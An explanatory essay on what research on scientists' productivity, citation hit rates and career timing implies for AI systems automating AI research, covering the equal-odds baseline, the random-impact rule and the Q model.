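# What the statistics of human scientific creativity imply for automated AI research

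## The question and the ideas it rests on

For about a century, researchers who study science have counted scientists' papers and citations to find out who makes the important discoveries and when in their careers they make them. They have repeatedly found that scientists who publish more also tend to have more very successful papers, that a scientist's most successful paper can come early or late in their career, and that a small share of papers receives a large share of citations.

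The companies that build the leading AI systems now use those systems to do a growing part of their research, and an AI system can make attempts faster than any human team can. If human breakthroughs follow the number of attempts, will a research group that goes from a hundred experiments a month to ten thousand make breakthroughs in AI a hundred times as often? The answer matters more here than it would in chemistry, because AI research produces AI systems that are better at research, so a gain in one round can speed up the next.

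### One project, from idea to result

The language models behind chatbots use a mechanism called attention, which compares each word of a text with all the words before it, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Sparse attention makes only some of these comparisons and so needs less computation. There are many ways to choose which comparisons to drop, and nobody can tell without trying whether the model will get worse, or by how much. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and one had spent at least a month on different variants of sparse attention.

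The work of such a month can be divided using *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which the research organisation Epoch AI lists over sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Deciding here means judging that the amount of computation needed for long texts is a problem worth a month of someone's time when there are a dozen others to work on. Designing means choosing which comparisons the model should drop, how big a model to test on and what baseline to measure it against. Someone then writes and debugs the code, which can be slow because a mistake may raise no error and only make the model slightly worse. The run trains the altered model for hours or weeks, and someone has to watch it and restart it when a machine fails. The results are then awkward to interpret. If the sparse model does worse, the idea may be bad, the code may be wrong, or the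 test model may have been too small for the advantage to appear. Finally, the researchers tell their colleagues what they found.

Owen's interviewees described hypotheses and planning as vital but quick. Coding and debugging took the time, even for senior people.

By late 2026 AI systems do much of the slow part of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch AI's phases to classify the work of the company's coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs to carry out tasks with many steps. In January the agents mostly produced code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of everything, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what they wrote. People at OpenAI set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a method up. In *When AI builds itself*,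 Anthropic reports much the same division for its Claude models, which can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but fall well short of them in choosing goals. Both companies sell AI products, so their claims about what these systems do well call for some caution. Their reports of the systems' limits are easier to believe, because the companies have less incentive to make them.

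"Doing" a task is also a matter of degree. On Epoch AI's scale, 0 means that AI adds nothing, 3 means that it does large chunks while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces, and 5 means that it works with little or no human involvement. Much of it falls in the middle, and the division of work between people and AI is changing. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI researchers credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's agent Codex had helped generate key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

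Academic scientists also usually choose the research question themselves. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the AI what might be worth investigating, but they typically brought their own specific research question and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

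### Counting attempts

Suppose the researcher tests forty variants of sparse attention, and two beat the best known method. Output is the number of works a person or system produces, here forty experiments. Hits are works above a stated bar of impact or success, here the two successful variants. The hit rate is hits divided by output, here 5 per cent.

But the researcher may then write a single paper about the two variants that worked. A count of papers would include that one paper, which is a hit only if it is, say, among the most cited 1 per cent of its year, and would leave out the thirty-eight failures. This makes it hard to apply findings about human careers to machines. Career studies count papers, whereas an automated system's attempts are usually experiments or candidate programs, and researchers discard most of their bad attempts before writing a paper. A hit rate per paper is therefore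 a poor guide to a hit rate per experiment.

Another researcher might have found the same two variants with fifteen experiments. The difference is research taste, which is skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from results. Anthropic's definition also includes a sense of which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Forecasters who model taste mathematically use the word more narrowly, to mean the value gained per experiment.

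All forty variants also need processors to run on. Experiment compute is the computing power available for testing ideas, rather than for training the finished product or serving customers. Together with coding speed, it determines experiment throughput, which is the number of experiments a group can run in a given time. A trial may need only a few chips for a small model but thousands at full size, so the cost of forty experiments can vary widely.

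A verifier is a quick, reliable check of whether an attempt worked, such as a proof checker or a benchmark score. Anthropic uses one in a test that it repeats with each model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible, and the result is verified by timing the code and running the same correctness checks as before. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. A system with a verifier can fail hundreds of times and keep the one success, but otherwise someone has to sort the attempts before they are of much use. One of Owen's interviewees raised this problem, noting that when an agent tries a new architecture and reports failure, it is hard to tell whether the architecture is bad or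 the agent made a mistake in the code.

A score can also be reliable without measuring what people care about. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of production size, so although the agents had many hits by the rubric, they seem to have had fewer by the standard it was meant to represent.

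### Ordinary variation and heavy tails

Nobody is twice the average height, and in a group of a hundred adults, the tallest contributes barely more than 1 per cent of the combined height. Heights approximately follow a normal distribution, in which most values are close to the average and the chance of a more extreme value shrinks faster and faster with distance from the average.

In a group of a hundred people, the richest may hold a quarter of the total wealth or more. Wealth has a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that a few very large values make up much of the total. Citations are distributed this way too. A paper with a hundred times the average number of citations is rare, but any large field has some.

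Persistence helps much more if the value of research attempts has a heavy tail than if it is distributed like height. If it were distributed like height, the best of a thousand attempts would be only slightly better than the best of the first hundred. With a heavy tail, the thousandth attempt could be worth more than all the earlier ones together, so a researcher can fail nearly always and still do very well. Whether experiments in AI research have such a tail is an empirical question. One of the five AI company researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) thought that they probably do, but this is only an informed impression.

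### Why citations, and how they mislead

Comparing whole careers requires a measure of impact that exists for nearly every paper in every decade, and citations are about the only candidate. Prizes are too rare, and most papers have no expert ratings. An author who cites an earlier paper has usually found some use for it, and databases hold many millions of dated citations.

Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's worth, however. Papers on fashionable topics get more citations because more people write about those topics, and authors copy references from one another, so well-known papers become better known. This probably gives citations a heavier tail than the value of the ideas themselves. If so, a forecaster who assumes the two distributions have the same shape will expect too much from generating more ideas. Field size also distorts citation counts. A routine paper on language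 models has tens of thousands of potential citers, while an excellent paper in a small branch of mathematics may have fifty.

Researchers can correct for field size, at least roughly, by comparing a paper only with others from the same field and year. Delay is harder to correct for. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, a design for neural networks that process sequences. Its citations stayed modest for over a decade, then rose into the tens of thousands after faster hardware and larger datasets made the method practical. A study that scored the paper after five years would have missed one of the field's biggest hits. A company's private improvement to its training code gets no citations, so the bar for a hit inside AI companies has to be something else, usually a benchmark score or a saving in compute.

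### Two inferences

The number of hits equals output times the hit rate. People disagree about what happens to the hit rate when a machine produces the output.

One inference is that success depends mainly on the number of attempts. In the equal-odds baseline, a model that the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed for human creators, the share of attempts that succeed does not depend on how many a person makes. If that holds for machines, a system of ordinary ability that makes a hundred times as many attempts gets about a hundred times as many successes. Anthropic makes a related argument. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design beneath today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between is incremental: people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view, progress depends mostly on how fast one can run experiments and how many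 one can run at once. Even if Claude never acquires good taste, people who only set direction could each guide far more work than before.

The rival inference is that ability multiplies the value of every attempt, so quantity without taste achieves little. A human group that runs a hundred experiments a month with a hit rate of 2 per cent gets two hits. A system with a hit rate of 0.02 per cent needs ten thousand experiments, a hundred times as many, to get the same two. This is a weak point in Anthropic's argument. If the value of ideas is heavy-tailed, a rare idea like the Transformer may be worth more than a great many incremental ones, and a machine that produces only increments would be multiplying the less valuable part. The company concedes that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose problems, though it also suggests that taste may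 be another skill that AI systems are bad at for a time and then become good at.

Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much improving research taste would help. One said that many people already excel at selecting experiments, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can be at it. Others expected large gains from better planning and from AI systems that could read the entire research literature. If the first interviewee is right, taste matters a great deal up to the level of a good human researcher, but not much beyond that.

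### Why an AI system is not a scientist with a longer career

An automated researcher would differ in at least two ways from a very productive scientist who lives for a thousand years.

Career records pool the work of people who differ in training, temperament and stubbornness, and who therefore make different mistakes. A thousand copies of one AI model share everything they learned in training. Randomness in their answers and different instructions add some variety, but the copies will still tend to propose the same ideas and overlook the same alternatives. If ten copies all propose the same pattern of sparse attention, we learn hardly more than we would from one. We can therefore learn little from the statistics of human attempts about attempts as similar as these. Copies have an advantage in coordination, though, which one of Forethought's interviewees thought could be large, since human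 companies lose a lot of effort to poor communication.

The other problem is that an AI system has plenty of time for attempts, but each one uses up compute. A human scientist's attempts mainly use up the scientist's time, at least in fields without expensive equipment. Forethought's interviewers asked their five researchers to imagine that every employee of an AI company gets thirty digital copies, each thinking thirty times as fast as a person, while compute for experiments and training keeps growing only at its recent pace. The copies would do 900 times as much mental labour. The researchers guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, so even the highest guess was a forty-fifth of the increase in labour. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

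The five interviewees came from the interviewers' own networks, spoke in March 2024 and were very unsure of their numbers. Their reasoning is more useful than their estimates. They said that most of the time spent on a small experiment goes into coding it, so abundant AI labour could make it easy to run many more. But some methods fail on small models and work on large ones. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers may do nothing for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, although it works for the much larger GPT-3 and GPT-4. A system that ran a million small trials on models the size of GPT-2 could have discarded that method every time.

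## Do the scientists who publish more have more breakthroughs?

Simonton's equal-odds baseline grew out of a theory about how an individual thinks. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that people make discoveries by blind variation and selective retention, meaning they come up with ideas without knowing which will work, test them, and keep the ones that do. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, recounts the theory's history and admits to some mistakes in developing it, including equating "blind" with "random", which Campbell never did. A blind guess can be sensible, as long as the person doesn't know beforehand whether it is right.

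James Watson's work on DNA is an example. Watson used molecular models to try four ways the molecule's four bases might pair up. Simonton (2012) recounts in *Assessing Scientific Creativity* that only one worked, and that Watson had preferred another, in which each base paired with its own kind.

Simonton expresses the theory in a formula. For the person who has an idea, its creativity is

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

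where p is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the person knew about its usefulness in advance. All of them run from 0 to 1. An unusual idea (p = 0.1) that works well (u = 0.9) and began as a hunch (v = 0.5) scores about 0.41. Because the terms multiply, an idea that is commonplace, useless or obvious scores close to zero, whatever its other merits, so very creative ideas are rare.

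The term v is close to what AI researchers mean by taste. A person with good taste knows more in advance about which ideas will work. Under the formula, that person's successes are less creative because they are less surprising. But the person also needs fewer trials to reach them, which would matter more to a company paying for the trials.

When v is low, nobody can have only good ideas. A fuller statement of the theory, *Scientific Creativity* (2021), concludes that scientists who want more creative ideas must risk having proportionately more uncreative ones. The quality of output should therefore rise with its quantity, both between scientists and between periods of one scientist's career.

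### The equation and what it leaves open

Researchers can't easily count the ideas in someone's head, so in the 1980s Simonton applied the theory to finished works. This became the equal-odds baseline:

H = ρT + e

H is a person's number of hits, T is their total output, and ρ is the average hit rate. The residual e is the person's hits minus the number expected at the average rate. If ρ is 5 per cent, someone with 40 papers should have about two hits and someone with 200 should have about ten.

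The baseline also requires that the hit rate, H/T, be uncorrelated with output. This assumption could easily be false. A graph of hits against output would bend upwards if prolific scientists had better hit rates than others, and flatten out if they spread their good ideas over more papers.

The residual in the equation allows for differences in people's hit rates. *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* (2022), which tests the model with newer statistical methods, cites evidence of "mass producers", who publish many papers that are rarely cited, and "perfectionists", who publish rarely but nearly always with high impact. The baseline can accommodate both if they are balanced by prolific authors with high hit rates and occasional authors with low ones. These differences make the number of hits vary more among scientists who publish more. If hit rates range from 2 to 8 per cent,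 scientists with 50 papers will have between one and four hits, and those with 200 will have between four and sixteen.

The baseline implies only that you can't predict a scientist's hit rate from their output, or their output from their hit rate. It gives no reason to think that output matters more. In the example just given, a scientist with 50 papers and a hit rate of 8 per cent has four hits, as many as one with 200 papers and a hit rate of 2 per cent. Popular accounts tend to miss this point. The blogger Young, for instance, concludes from Simonton's work that how much one produces is the most important determinant of creative success, and advises readers to produce more.

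### Small samples of famous people

Simonton's own historical evidence comes from small groups of very successful people. *Abstracts 1-199*, his list of publication summaries, includes a 1977 study that divided the lives of ten classical composers into five-year periods and counted the major and minor works in each. The number of major works in a period depended on the total number of works and, to a good degree, on chance.

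In 1985 Simonton studied the careers of ten psychologists who had won the same award for distinguished scientific contributions. He compared four accounts of how the proportion of major works changes over a career: it rises as expertise accumulates, falls as youthful enthusiasm fades, peaks partway through, or stays constant. A constant proportion fitted best. With only ten careers, though, it must have been hard to tell a constant proportion from one that changes slowly.

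*Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* has a somewhat larger sample, 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. The number of papers on which a surgeon was first author correlated at 0.62 with total citations and at 0.86 with the number of those papers that had been cited at least once. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line.) These figures support the baseline less strongly than their size suggests, because hits are a part of output, so people who publish more will usually have more hits unless their hit rate falls steeply. The second correlation also counts a paper as a hit if it has a single citation. If four papers in five meet that low standard, counting hits is nearly the same as counting papers.

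The shape of the relation between papers and hits is better evidence, and it favours the baseline, at least for these 50 surgeons. A straight line in which hits are proportional to papers predicted their records better than a line with a freely fitted height and slope.

### What if everyone had the same hit rate?

Even if all scientists were equally good, some would have more hits than others with the same output, just by luck. *Strict Equal Odds* (Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues, 2020) presents a test that separates luck from real differences in hit rate. The test needs only the summary figures that older studies published.

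Suppose every scientist in a group publishes 20 papers, and each paper has a 10 per cent chance of being a hit. The average scientist has two hits, but some have none and a few have five. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8. Now suppose that half the group has a hit rate of 5 per cent and the other half 15 per cent. The average is still two hits, but the variance rises to 2.75, because the differences in hit rate add to the variation from luck. Observing a variance of 2.75 instead of the expected 1.8 would therefore be evidence that the scientists' hit rates differ.

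Output also varies in real data, so Forthmann and colleagues look at the residual variance, which is the variance in hits left after the equation accounts for output. They compare the observed residual variance with what strict equal odds would produce, where everyone has the same hit rate. If the observed variance is larger, and the baseline otherwise holds, hit rates differ between people. If it is significantly smaller, that casts doubt on the baseline itself. Differences between people can only add variance, so hits spread more evenly than luck alone would spread them can't come from independent chances.

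Forthmann and colleagues tried the test on data about scientific productivity, on brainstorming studies, and on divergent-thinking tests, in which people list as many ideas as they can, such as uses for a brick. They concluded that the baseline has strong heuristic value. This is a fairly modest claim that the baseline is a useful standard of comparison, much as a fair coin is for someone who suspects that a coin is bent. The brainstorming data are much less filtered than lists of publications, since they contain nearly every idea that people voiced.

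The neurosurgeons almost certainly did not all have the same underlying rate of citations per paper. A model that gave each surgeon an individual rate predicted their records far better than one that gave all 50 the same rate, and six surgeons had clearly higher rates than almost all the others. *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* attributes the individual rates to some mixture of ability, institution and luck. Luck could account for much of the variation, since citations are heavy-tailed and a single famous paper can greatly raise a surgeon's average. The surgeons were harder to tell apart when a hit was defined as any paper cited at least once.

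### Millions of careers

Samples of ten or fifty people are too small to settle whether prolific scientists have higher hit rates. In *How Many Is Too Many?*, Larivière and Costas (2016) used records of 28 million researchers who published their first paper between 1980 and 2013. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 1 per cent most cited in its field and year, excluding self-citations. If output and hit rate were unrelated, about 1 per cent of papers would be hits at every level of output.

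Among researchers who started between 1981 and 1985, those who published more had a larger share of their papers in the top group, in every broad field. In medicine and the life sciences, researchers with fewer than ten papers generally had less than 1 per cent of them in the top group, while those with more than 200 had 2 to 3 per cent. So a researcher with 200 papers would have four to six hits, compared with two at the baseline rate. The curves are fitted to averages for everyone with the same number of papers, so their close fit doesn't show how much individuals vary.

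Researchers who started between 2009 and 2013 had a more mixed record. In medicine and the life sciences, the share of their papers that were hits rose with output until about 15 papers and then declined. The share also declined at high output in the social sciences and in law, arts and humanities. In the natural sciences it kept rising, and some groups with more than 40 papers reached five to seven times the world average. Larivière and Costas suggest that young researchers without permanent jobs may feel unable to be selective.

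*Quantity and/or Quality?* (Sandström and van den Besselaar, 2016) found similar variation across fields in Sweden. It covered about 48,000 researchers and the 74,000 papers they published from 2008 to 2011. Its main definition of a hit was a paper in about the top 3.5 per cent by citations. In the life and medical sciences, researchers with five to eight papers averaged 0.20 hits, those with nine to sixteen averaged 0.51, and those with 17 to 32 averaged 1.07, so hits grew at least as fast as output. Hits grew roughly in proportion to output in agriculture and environmental science, as the baseline predicts, and more slowly than output in the social sciences.

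In computer science and mathematics, the category closest to AI research, researchers with five to eight papers averaged 0.14 hits, and so did those with more. This is only weak evidence against the idea that breakthroughs in AI increase with output, because the study counted mainly journal articles, and much of the important work in computer science appears at conferences. Sandström and van den Besselaar warn that their data may not represent these fields well.

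Across all fields, the most productive 6.3 per cent of the Swedish researchers published 37 per cent of the papers and 53 per cent of those in the top 1 per cent by citations. Their papers were nearly twice as likely to reach the top 1 per cent as everyone else's. But the correlation between a researcher's total output and their number of top 1 per cent papers was only about 0.5, so output accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that number. For papers in the top 10 per cent, the correlation was 0.78.

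Co-authorship complicates all these numbers, because both studies credit a paper in full to each of its authors. In Swedish chemistry, physics and engineering, the median number of co-authors was four but the mean was 15, so a few papers must have had enormous author lists. One successful paper from a large physics experiment can count as a hit for hundreds of people, who probably share dozens of other papers. When Sandström and van den Besselaar divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the correlations fell by 0.1 to 0.2.

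The equal-odds baseline is roughly right as a description, but in many fields prolific scientists have more breakthroughs than it predicts. This seems to be even stronger evidence than equal odds that quantity produces breakthroughs.

### Would the same scientist gain by publishing more?

Sandström and van den Besselaar write that higher productivity strongly increases the occurrence of breakthroughs, and they criticise funders who ask applicants for only their five or so best publications. They observe that prolific researchers have more hits and infer that publishing more would produce more hits, but their data can't support that inference.

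Talented scientists may write both more papers and better ones, and so may scientists with money, good students and a large laboratory. Larivière and Costas point out that researchers who publish a lot become well known and attract citations, and that well-known researchers in turn get more invitations to collaborate and more funding. In any of these cases, a scientist who wrote twice as many papers without gaining talent, money or fame might get few extra hits or none.

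Simonton's samples have a different problem because they contain only people who had already succeeded. Suppose historians notice a scientist only after five hits. A scientist with ten papers then needs a hit rate of 50 per cent, while one with 200 papers needs only 2.5 per cent. Their sample will leave out the many scientists who wrote little and had few hits, and the less productive scientists who remain will have unusually high hit rates. The hit rate can therefore be flat among eminent scientists even if it rises with productivity across the whole profession, as Larivière and Costas found for the older researchers. The neurosurgeon sample has a related problem, since surgeons who published little could not get into it.

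Comparing scientists with themselves removes stable differences between people. In *And, not or*, Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017) compared productive years with adjacent, less productive ones for each of 1,629 members of the US National Academy of Sciences, using nearly 195,000 of their papers. In productive years, a member's most cited paper tended to have more citations and the least cited paper fewer, while the average number of citations per paper was about the same.

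They then shuffled each member's citation counts at random among that member's papers and repeated the analysis. Shuffling breaks any connection between how many papers a member wrote in a year and how good those papers were. The shuffled careers gave almost the same result. A productive year contains more draws from the same distribution, so its best paper is better and its worst paper is worse. The real careers did slightly worse than the shuffled ones, which suggests that members' papers were slightly worse in years when they wrote more. For the best paper of the year, though, the difference between real and shuffled careers was statistically clear only in comparisons that included years further apart.

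These results are consistent with each other if something stable about a scientist or a laboratory raises both output and hit rate. Prolific scientists would then have higher hit rates than others, but a given scientist's extra papers would be about as good as the rest of their work. Some models of scientific careers include such a personal factor, called Q.

Even the comparison within careers is observational. A scientist may publish more in some years because several good projects happened to finish at the same time. Michalska-Smith and Allesina say that their results do not prove causation, and that scientists who raise their publication rate will not necessarily produce their best paper.

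### The ideas nobody published

A more serious difficulty in applying any of this to machines is that Simonton counted publications, while Campbell's theory was about thoughts, most of which come to nothing. Counting publications made the theory testable but left out the thoughts that people had already rejected. Simonton now calls this move from thoughts to finished products a "misleading extrapolation".

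A scientist rejects most ideas within seconds or after a little arithmetic. *Scientific Creativity* describes how scientists use thought experiments to select the best option for a real test. Other ideas are dropped at laboratory meetings, and those that get further must still get past colleagues who read drafts and referees who judge grant proposals and manuscripts. Inventors go through a similar process. Kaufman and Gregoire, in *Why Creativity Is a Numbers Game*, cite Thomas Edison as proof that great creators fail often, since about a third of his patent applications failed and most of his 1,093 successful ones led nowhere. But a patent application comes late in the process, so patent counts omit earlier failures, such as the light bulb filaments Edison tested that failed on durability or some other requirement.

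Suppose three scientists publish 10, 20 and 40 papers and have one, two and four hits. Each has a hit rate of 10 per cent, which exactly matches the equal-odds baseline. But suppose each had ten ideas for every paper and dropped the other nine. The first scientist had 100 ideas, published 10 and got one hit. How many hits would this scientist have had after carrying out and publishing all 100?

It depends on how many good ideas were among the 90 that the scientist dropped:

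| How well the scientist chose | Hits among the 90 dropped ideas | Hits if all 100 become papers | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| Fairly well | 2 | 3 | 3% |
| No better than chance | 9 | 10 | 10% |

If the scientist had perfect judgement, writing ten times as many papers would produce no more hits, and the hit rate would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The hit rate stays at 10 per cent only in the last row, where the scientist chooses ideas no better than at random. So anyone who applies a hit rate from published papers to unfiltered ideas has assumed, probably without noticing, that scientists' judgement is worthless. We can't tell from career records which row is closest to the truth, because they contain no information about the 90 ideas. Even Young, who recommends producing more, concedes that typing random words and publishing them would increase the number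 of essays but reduce their quality to zero.

More ideas would produce proportionally more hits if the scientist still chose among them equally well. In the example, 1,000 ideas of the same quality would lead to 100 papers and ten hits. An AI system with a verifier already has such a filter. Without a verifier, somebody must reject nine out of ten ideas before they use up experiment compute, or the company must pay to test them all.

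## When the best work comes, and how much scientists differ

If a scientist's papers are like draws from a distribution, as Michalska-Smith and Allesina's shuffled careers suggest, the best one could come at any time. The careers of two Nobel laureates fit this idea. Frank Wilczek won the physics prize for his first published paper, and John Fenn won the chemistry prize for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

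In 2016, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tested the idea in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They began with 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, and kept the 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers in all and at least one every five years. They scored each paper by its citations in the ten years after publication. Their database included only citations from other *Physical Review* papers, so the scores are low, and just 5 per cent of these physicists ever wrote a paper that reached 200.

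Most of the physicists published their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their career. This could be because scientists become less creative with age, or because many of these careers ended soon after 20 years and contained few late papers. To test this, Sinatra's team also shuffled the citation counts within each career. If creativity faded, the most cited paper would come earlier in the real careers than in the shuffled ones, but the two sets were indistinguishable. The most cited paper was equally likely to be at any position in the sequence of a physicist's papers.

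This pattern is called the random-impact rule. The papers just before and after a scientist's best paper were cited no more than usual, so there was no build-up to it and no lasting benefit from it. The rule also held in biology, chemistry, cognitive science, ecology, economics and neuroscience.

The random-impact rule concerns the order of papers within one career, whereas the equal-odds baseline compares scientists who publish different numbers of papers. The rule would hold even if all of one scientist's papers were a hundred times as good as another's.

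### Why luck alone is not enough

The simplest explanation for random timing is that all scientists draw their papers from the same distribution and differ only in how many they write. Sinatra and colleagues built this model and found that it fails in two ways. The more papers a physicist writes, the better their best paper tends to be, but the increase is steeper than the model predicts. Physicists with a very successful best paper also tend to have well-cited papers throughout their career, and this link is stronger than the model predicts.

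They therefore gave each scientist a personal multiplier:

impact = Q × p

Q stays the same for everything a scientist publishes. The luck term, p, is a fresh draw for each paper, from one distribution that all scientists share. In the fitted model, Q, p and the number of papers N all have lognormal distributions, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. These are the values for the 2,887 physicists, using natural logarithms:

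| | Mean of the logarithm | Variance of the logarithm | Typical value | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck, p | 0.92 | 0.93 | 2.5 | × 2.6 |
| Personal factor, Q | 0.93 | 0.21 | 2.5 | × 1.6 |
| Number of papers, N | 3.34 | 0.33 | 28 | × 1.8 |

A typical paper by a typical physicist therefore gets about six citations (2.5 × 2.5). The variances of the logarithms of luck and Q add up to 1.14, of which luck accounts for 0.93, or 82 per cent of the variation between single papers. But luck averages out over a career. For someone with 28 papers, the variance of their average luck is 0.93/28, or about 0.03, much smaller than the 0.21 for Q. One paper is therefore poor evidence of how good a physicist is, but 28 papers are fairly good evidence.

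The covariance between Q and N is 0.09, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. Physicists with twice as many papers have, on average, a Q about a fifth higher. This fits Larivière and Costas's finding that prolific researchers often have higher hit rates.

Luck (p) has zero covariance with both Q and N. Sinatra and colleagues take this to mean that scientists pick projects of random potential and differ in what they make of them. The citation data can't support that reading because they show only the product of Q and p. Suppose one physicist always picks projects with twice the usual potential and executes them averagely well, while another picks at random but gets twice as much out of each project. Their records would look the same. Q includes anything a scientist does consistently well, so it includes research taste.

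To estimate Q, Sinatra's team averaged the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, so a single success has little effect. If one of a scientist's 50 papers goes from 10 citations to 1,000, their Q rises by only about 10 per cent. The team also compared the first and second halves of 823 careers with at least 50 papers. In 95 per cent, Q changed by no more than luck would explain. This is decent evidence that physicists don't greatly improve or decline, but the test would miss moderate changes, because with 25 papers in each half, luck alone can easily shift an estimate by a fifth.

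The split between luck and Q is less certain than the table suggests. In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2020) fitted the same model to 28 creative fields, including hip-hop, film directing and zoology. They measured impact by citations for papers, number of ratings for films and books, and plays for songs. Luck accounted for 50 to 55 per cent of the variance in every field, and 52 per cent in theoretical computer science.

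For physics, the supplement to an earlier version by Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) gives a variance of 0.45 for luck and 0.38 for Q, so luck's share is 54 per cent instead of 82. They put all the fields on a common scale before fitting the model, which changes the variances, and used a different sample of physicists. The similarity of the results across such different fields is also a little suspicious, and may be partly due to the method. Q might explain anything from a fifth to a half of the variation between single papers.

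### Twice the output or twice the Q

Two hypothetical physicists, Anna and Ben, have each written 100 papers. Anna has a Q of 1.2, which is in about the bottom 5% of the sample. Ben has a Q of 10, which about one physicist in 700 would reach. Sinatra and colleagues calculate how many citations such a scientist's best paper should have, and how many more it would have if the scientist wrote twice as many papers. Doubling Q would double the citations of every paper.

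| | Best paper now | With twice the output | With twice the Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (Q = 1.2) | about 30 citations | about 37 | about 60 |
| Ben (Q = 10) | about 250 citations | over 300 | about 500 |

Writing twice as many papers improves the best one by only about a quarter, because the more papers someone has written, the harder it is to beat the best of them. With the fitted variance of luck, Anna or Ben would need to write roughly ten times as many papers to improve their best paper as much as doubling Q would.

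Sinatra and colleagues conclude that productivity alone does little for a scientist's chance of a very successful paper. That is a fair description of Anna, but for Ben it depends on what one counts. If a hit is a paper with at least 100 citations, the fitted values imply that Ben has about eight hits now and would have 15 with twice the output or 24 with twice the Q. His number of hits doubles with output, as in the equal-odds baseline, even though his best paper improves only slightly. Anna's hits would double too, but she can expect only about one hit in 7,000 papers, so doubling her output would hardly help her.

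A company that wants many useful improvements can therefore gain much more from quantity than one that is looking for a single enormous breakthrough.

### Streaks, prizes and early peaks

The random-impact rule describes when a scientist's best work comes, but not how the best works are spaced. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, examined the spacing for 20,040 scientists, 3,480 artists and 6,233 film directors, measuring impact by citations, auction prices and audience ratings respectively. Each of a person's three best works fell at a random point in the career, as the rule predicts, but the three tended to fall close together. A scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance, and the figures for artists and directors were similar.

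A simple model reproduces this pattern by assuming that each person works at their usual level except during one hot streak, when the level is higher. When Liu and colleagues fitted the model to real careers, allowing up to three streaks, 90 per cent of scientists had at least one, and 68 per cent of those had exactly one. A streak typically lasted 3.7 years and could start anywhere in the sequence of papers. Q is therefore not quite constant, though a short streak would be easy to miss when comparing the two halves of a career.

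The scientists did not publish more than usual during their hot streaks, so making more attempts can't have caused the streaks. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) mention a 2021 finding that a period of exploration precedes hot streaks. If the exploration helps to cause the streak, unsuccessful papers may be worth more than their own citations suggest.

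Nobel laureates are an apparent exception to the random-impact rule, probably because of how the prize works. Li, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific elite revisited*, reconstructed the careers of 545 of the 590 people who won a science Nobel between 1900 and 2016. The prize-winning work tended to come early in a laureate's sequence of papers. But the prize goes to living people, often decades after the discovery, so someone who makes a discovery at 30 is more likely to live long enough to win than someone who does so at 60. When Li's team removed the prize-winning papers, the three most cited of the remaining papers were randomly placed in the sequence.

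The laureates differed from other scientists mainly in how good their work was. Li and colleagues compared the more recent laureates with scientists who had started in the same field and year. In their first five years, the future laureates published almost twice as many papers and more than six times as many in the top 1 per cent by citations, so each of their papers was at least three times as likely to reach the top 1 per cent. They averaged 1.93 hot streaks before the prize, and 88 per cent of the prize-winning works came during one.

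The evidence on originality is harder to reconcile with random timing. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Peak Innovation in Scientific Careers* (Li, Livan and Righi, 2023) gives disruption scores to the papers of 27,641 computer scientists and 34,527 physicists with long careers. A paper's score is high when later papers cite it but not the earlier work it cites. In both fields, scientists' most disruptive paper tended to come earlier than it would if their papers were shuffled into random order. Their other papers from the same year were also more disruptive than usual.

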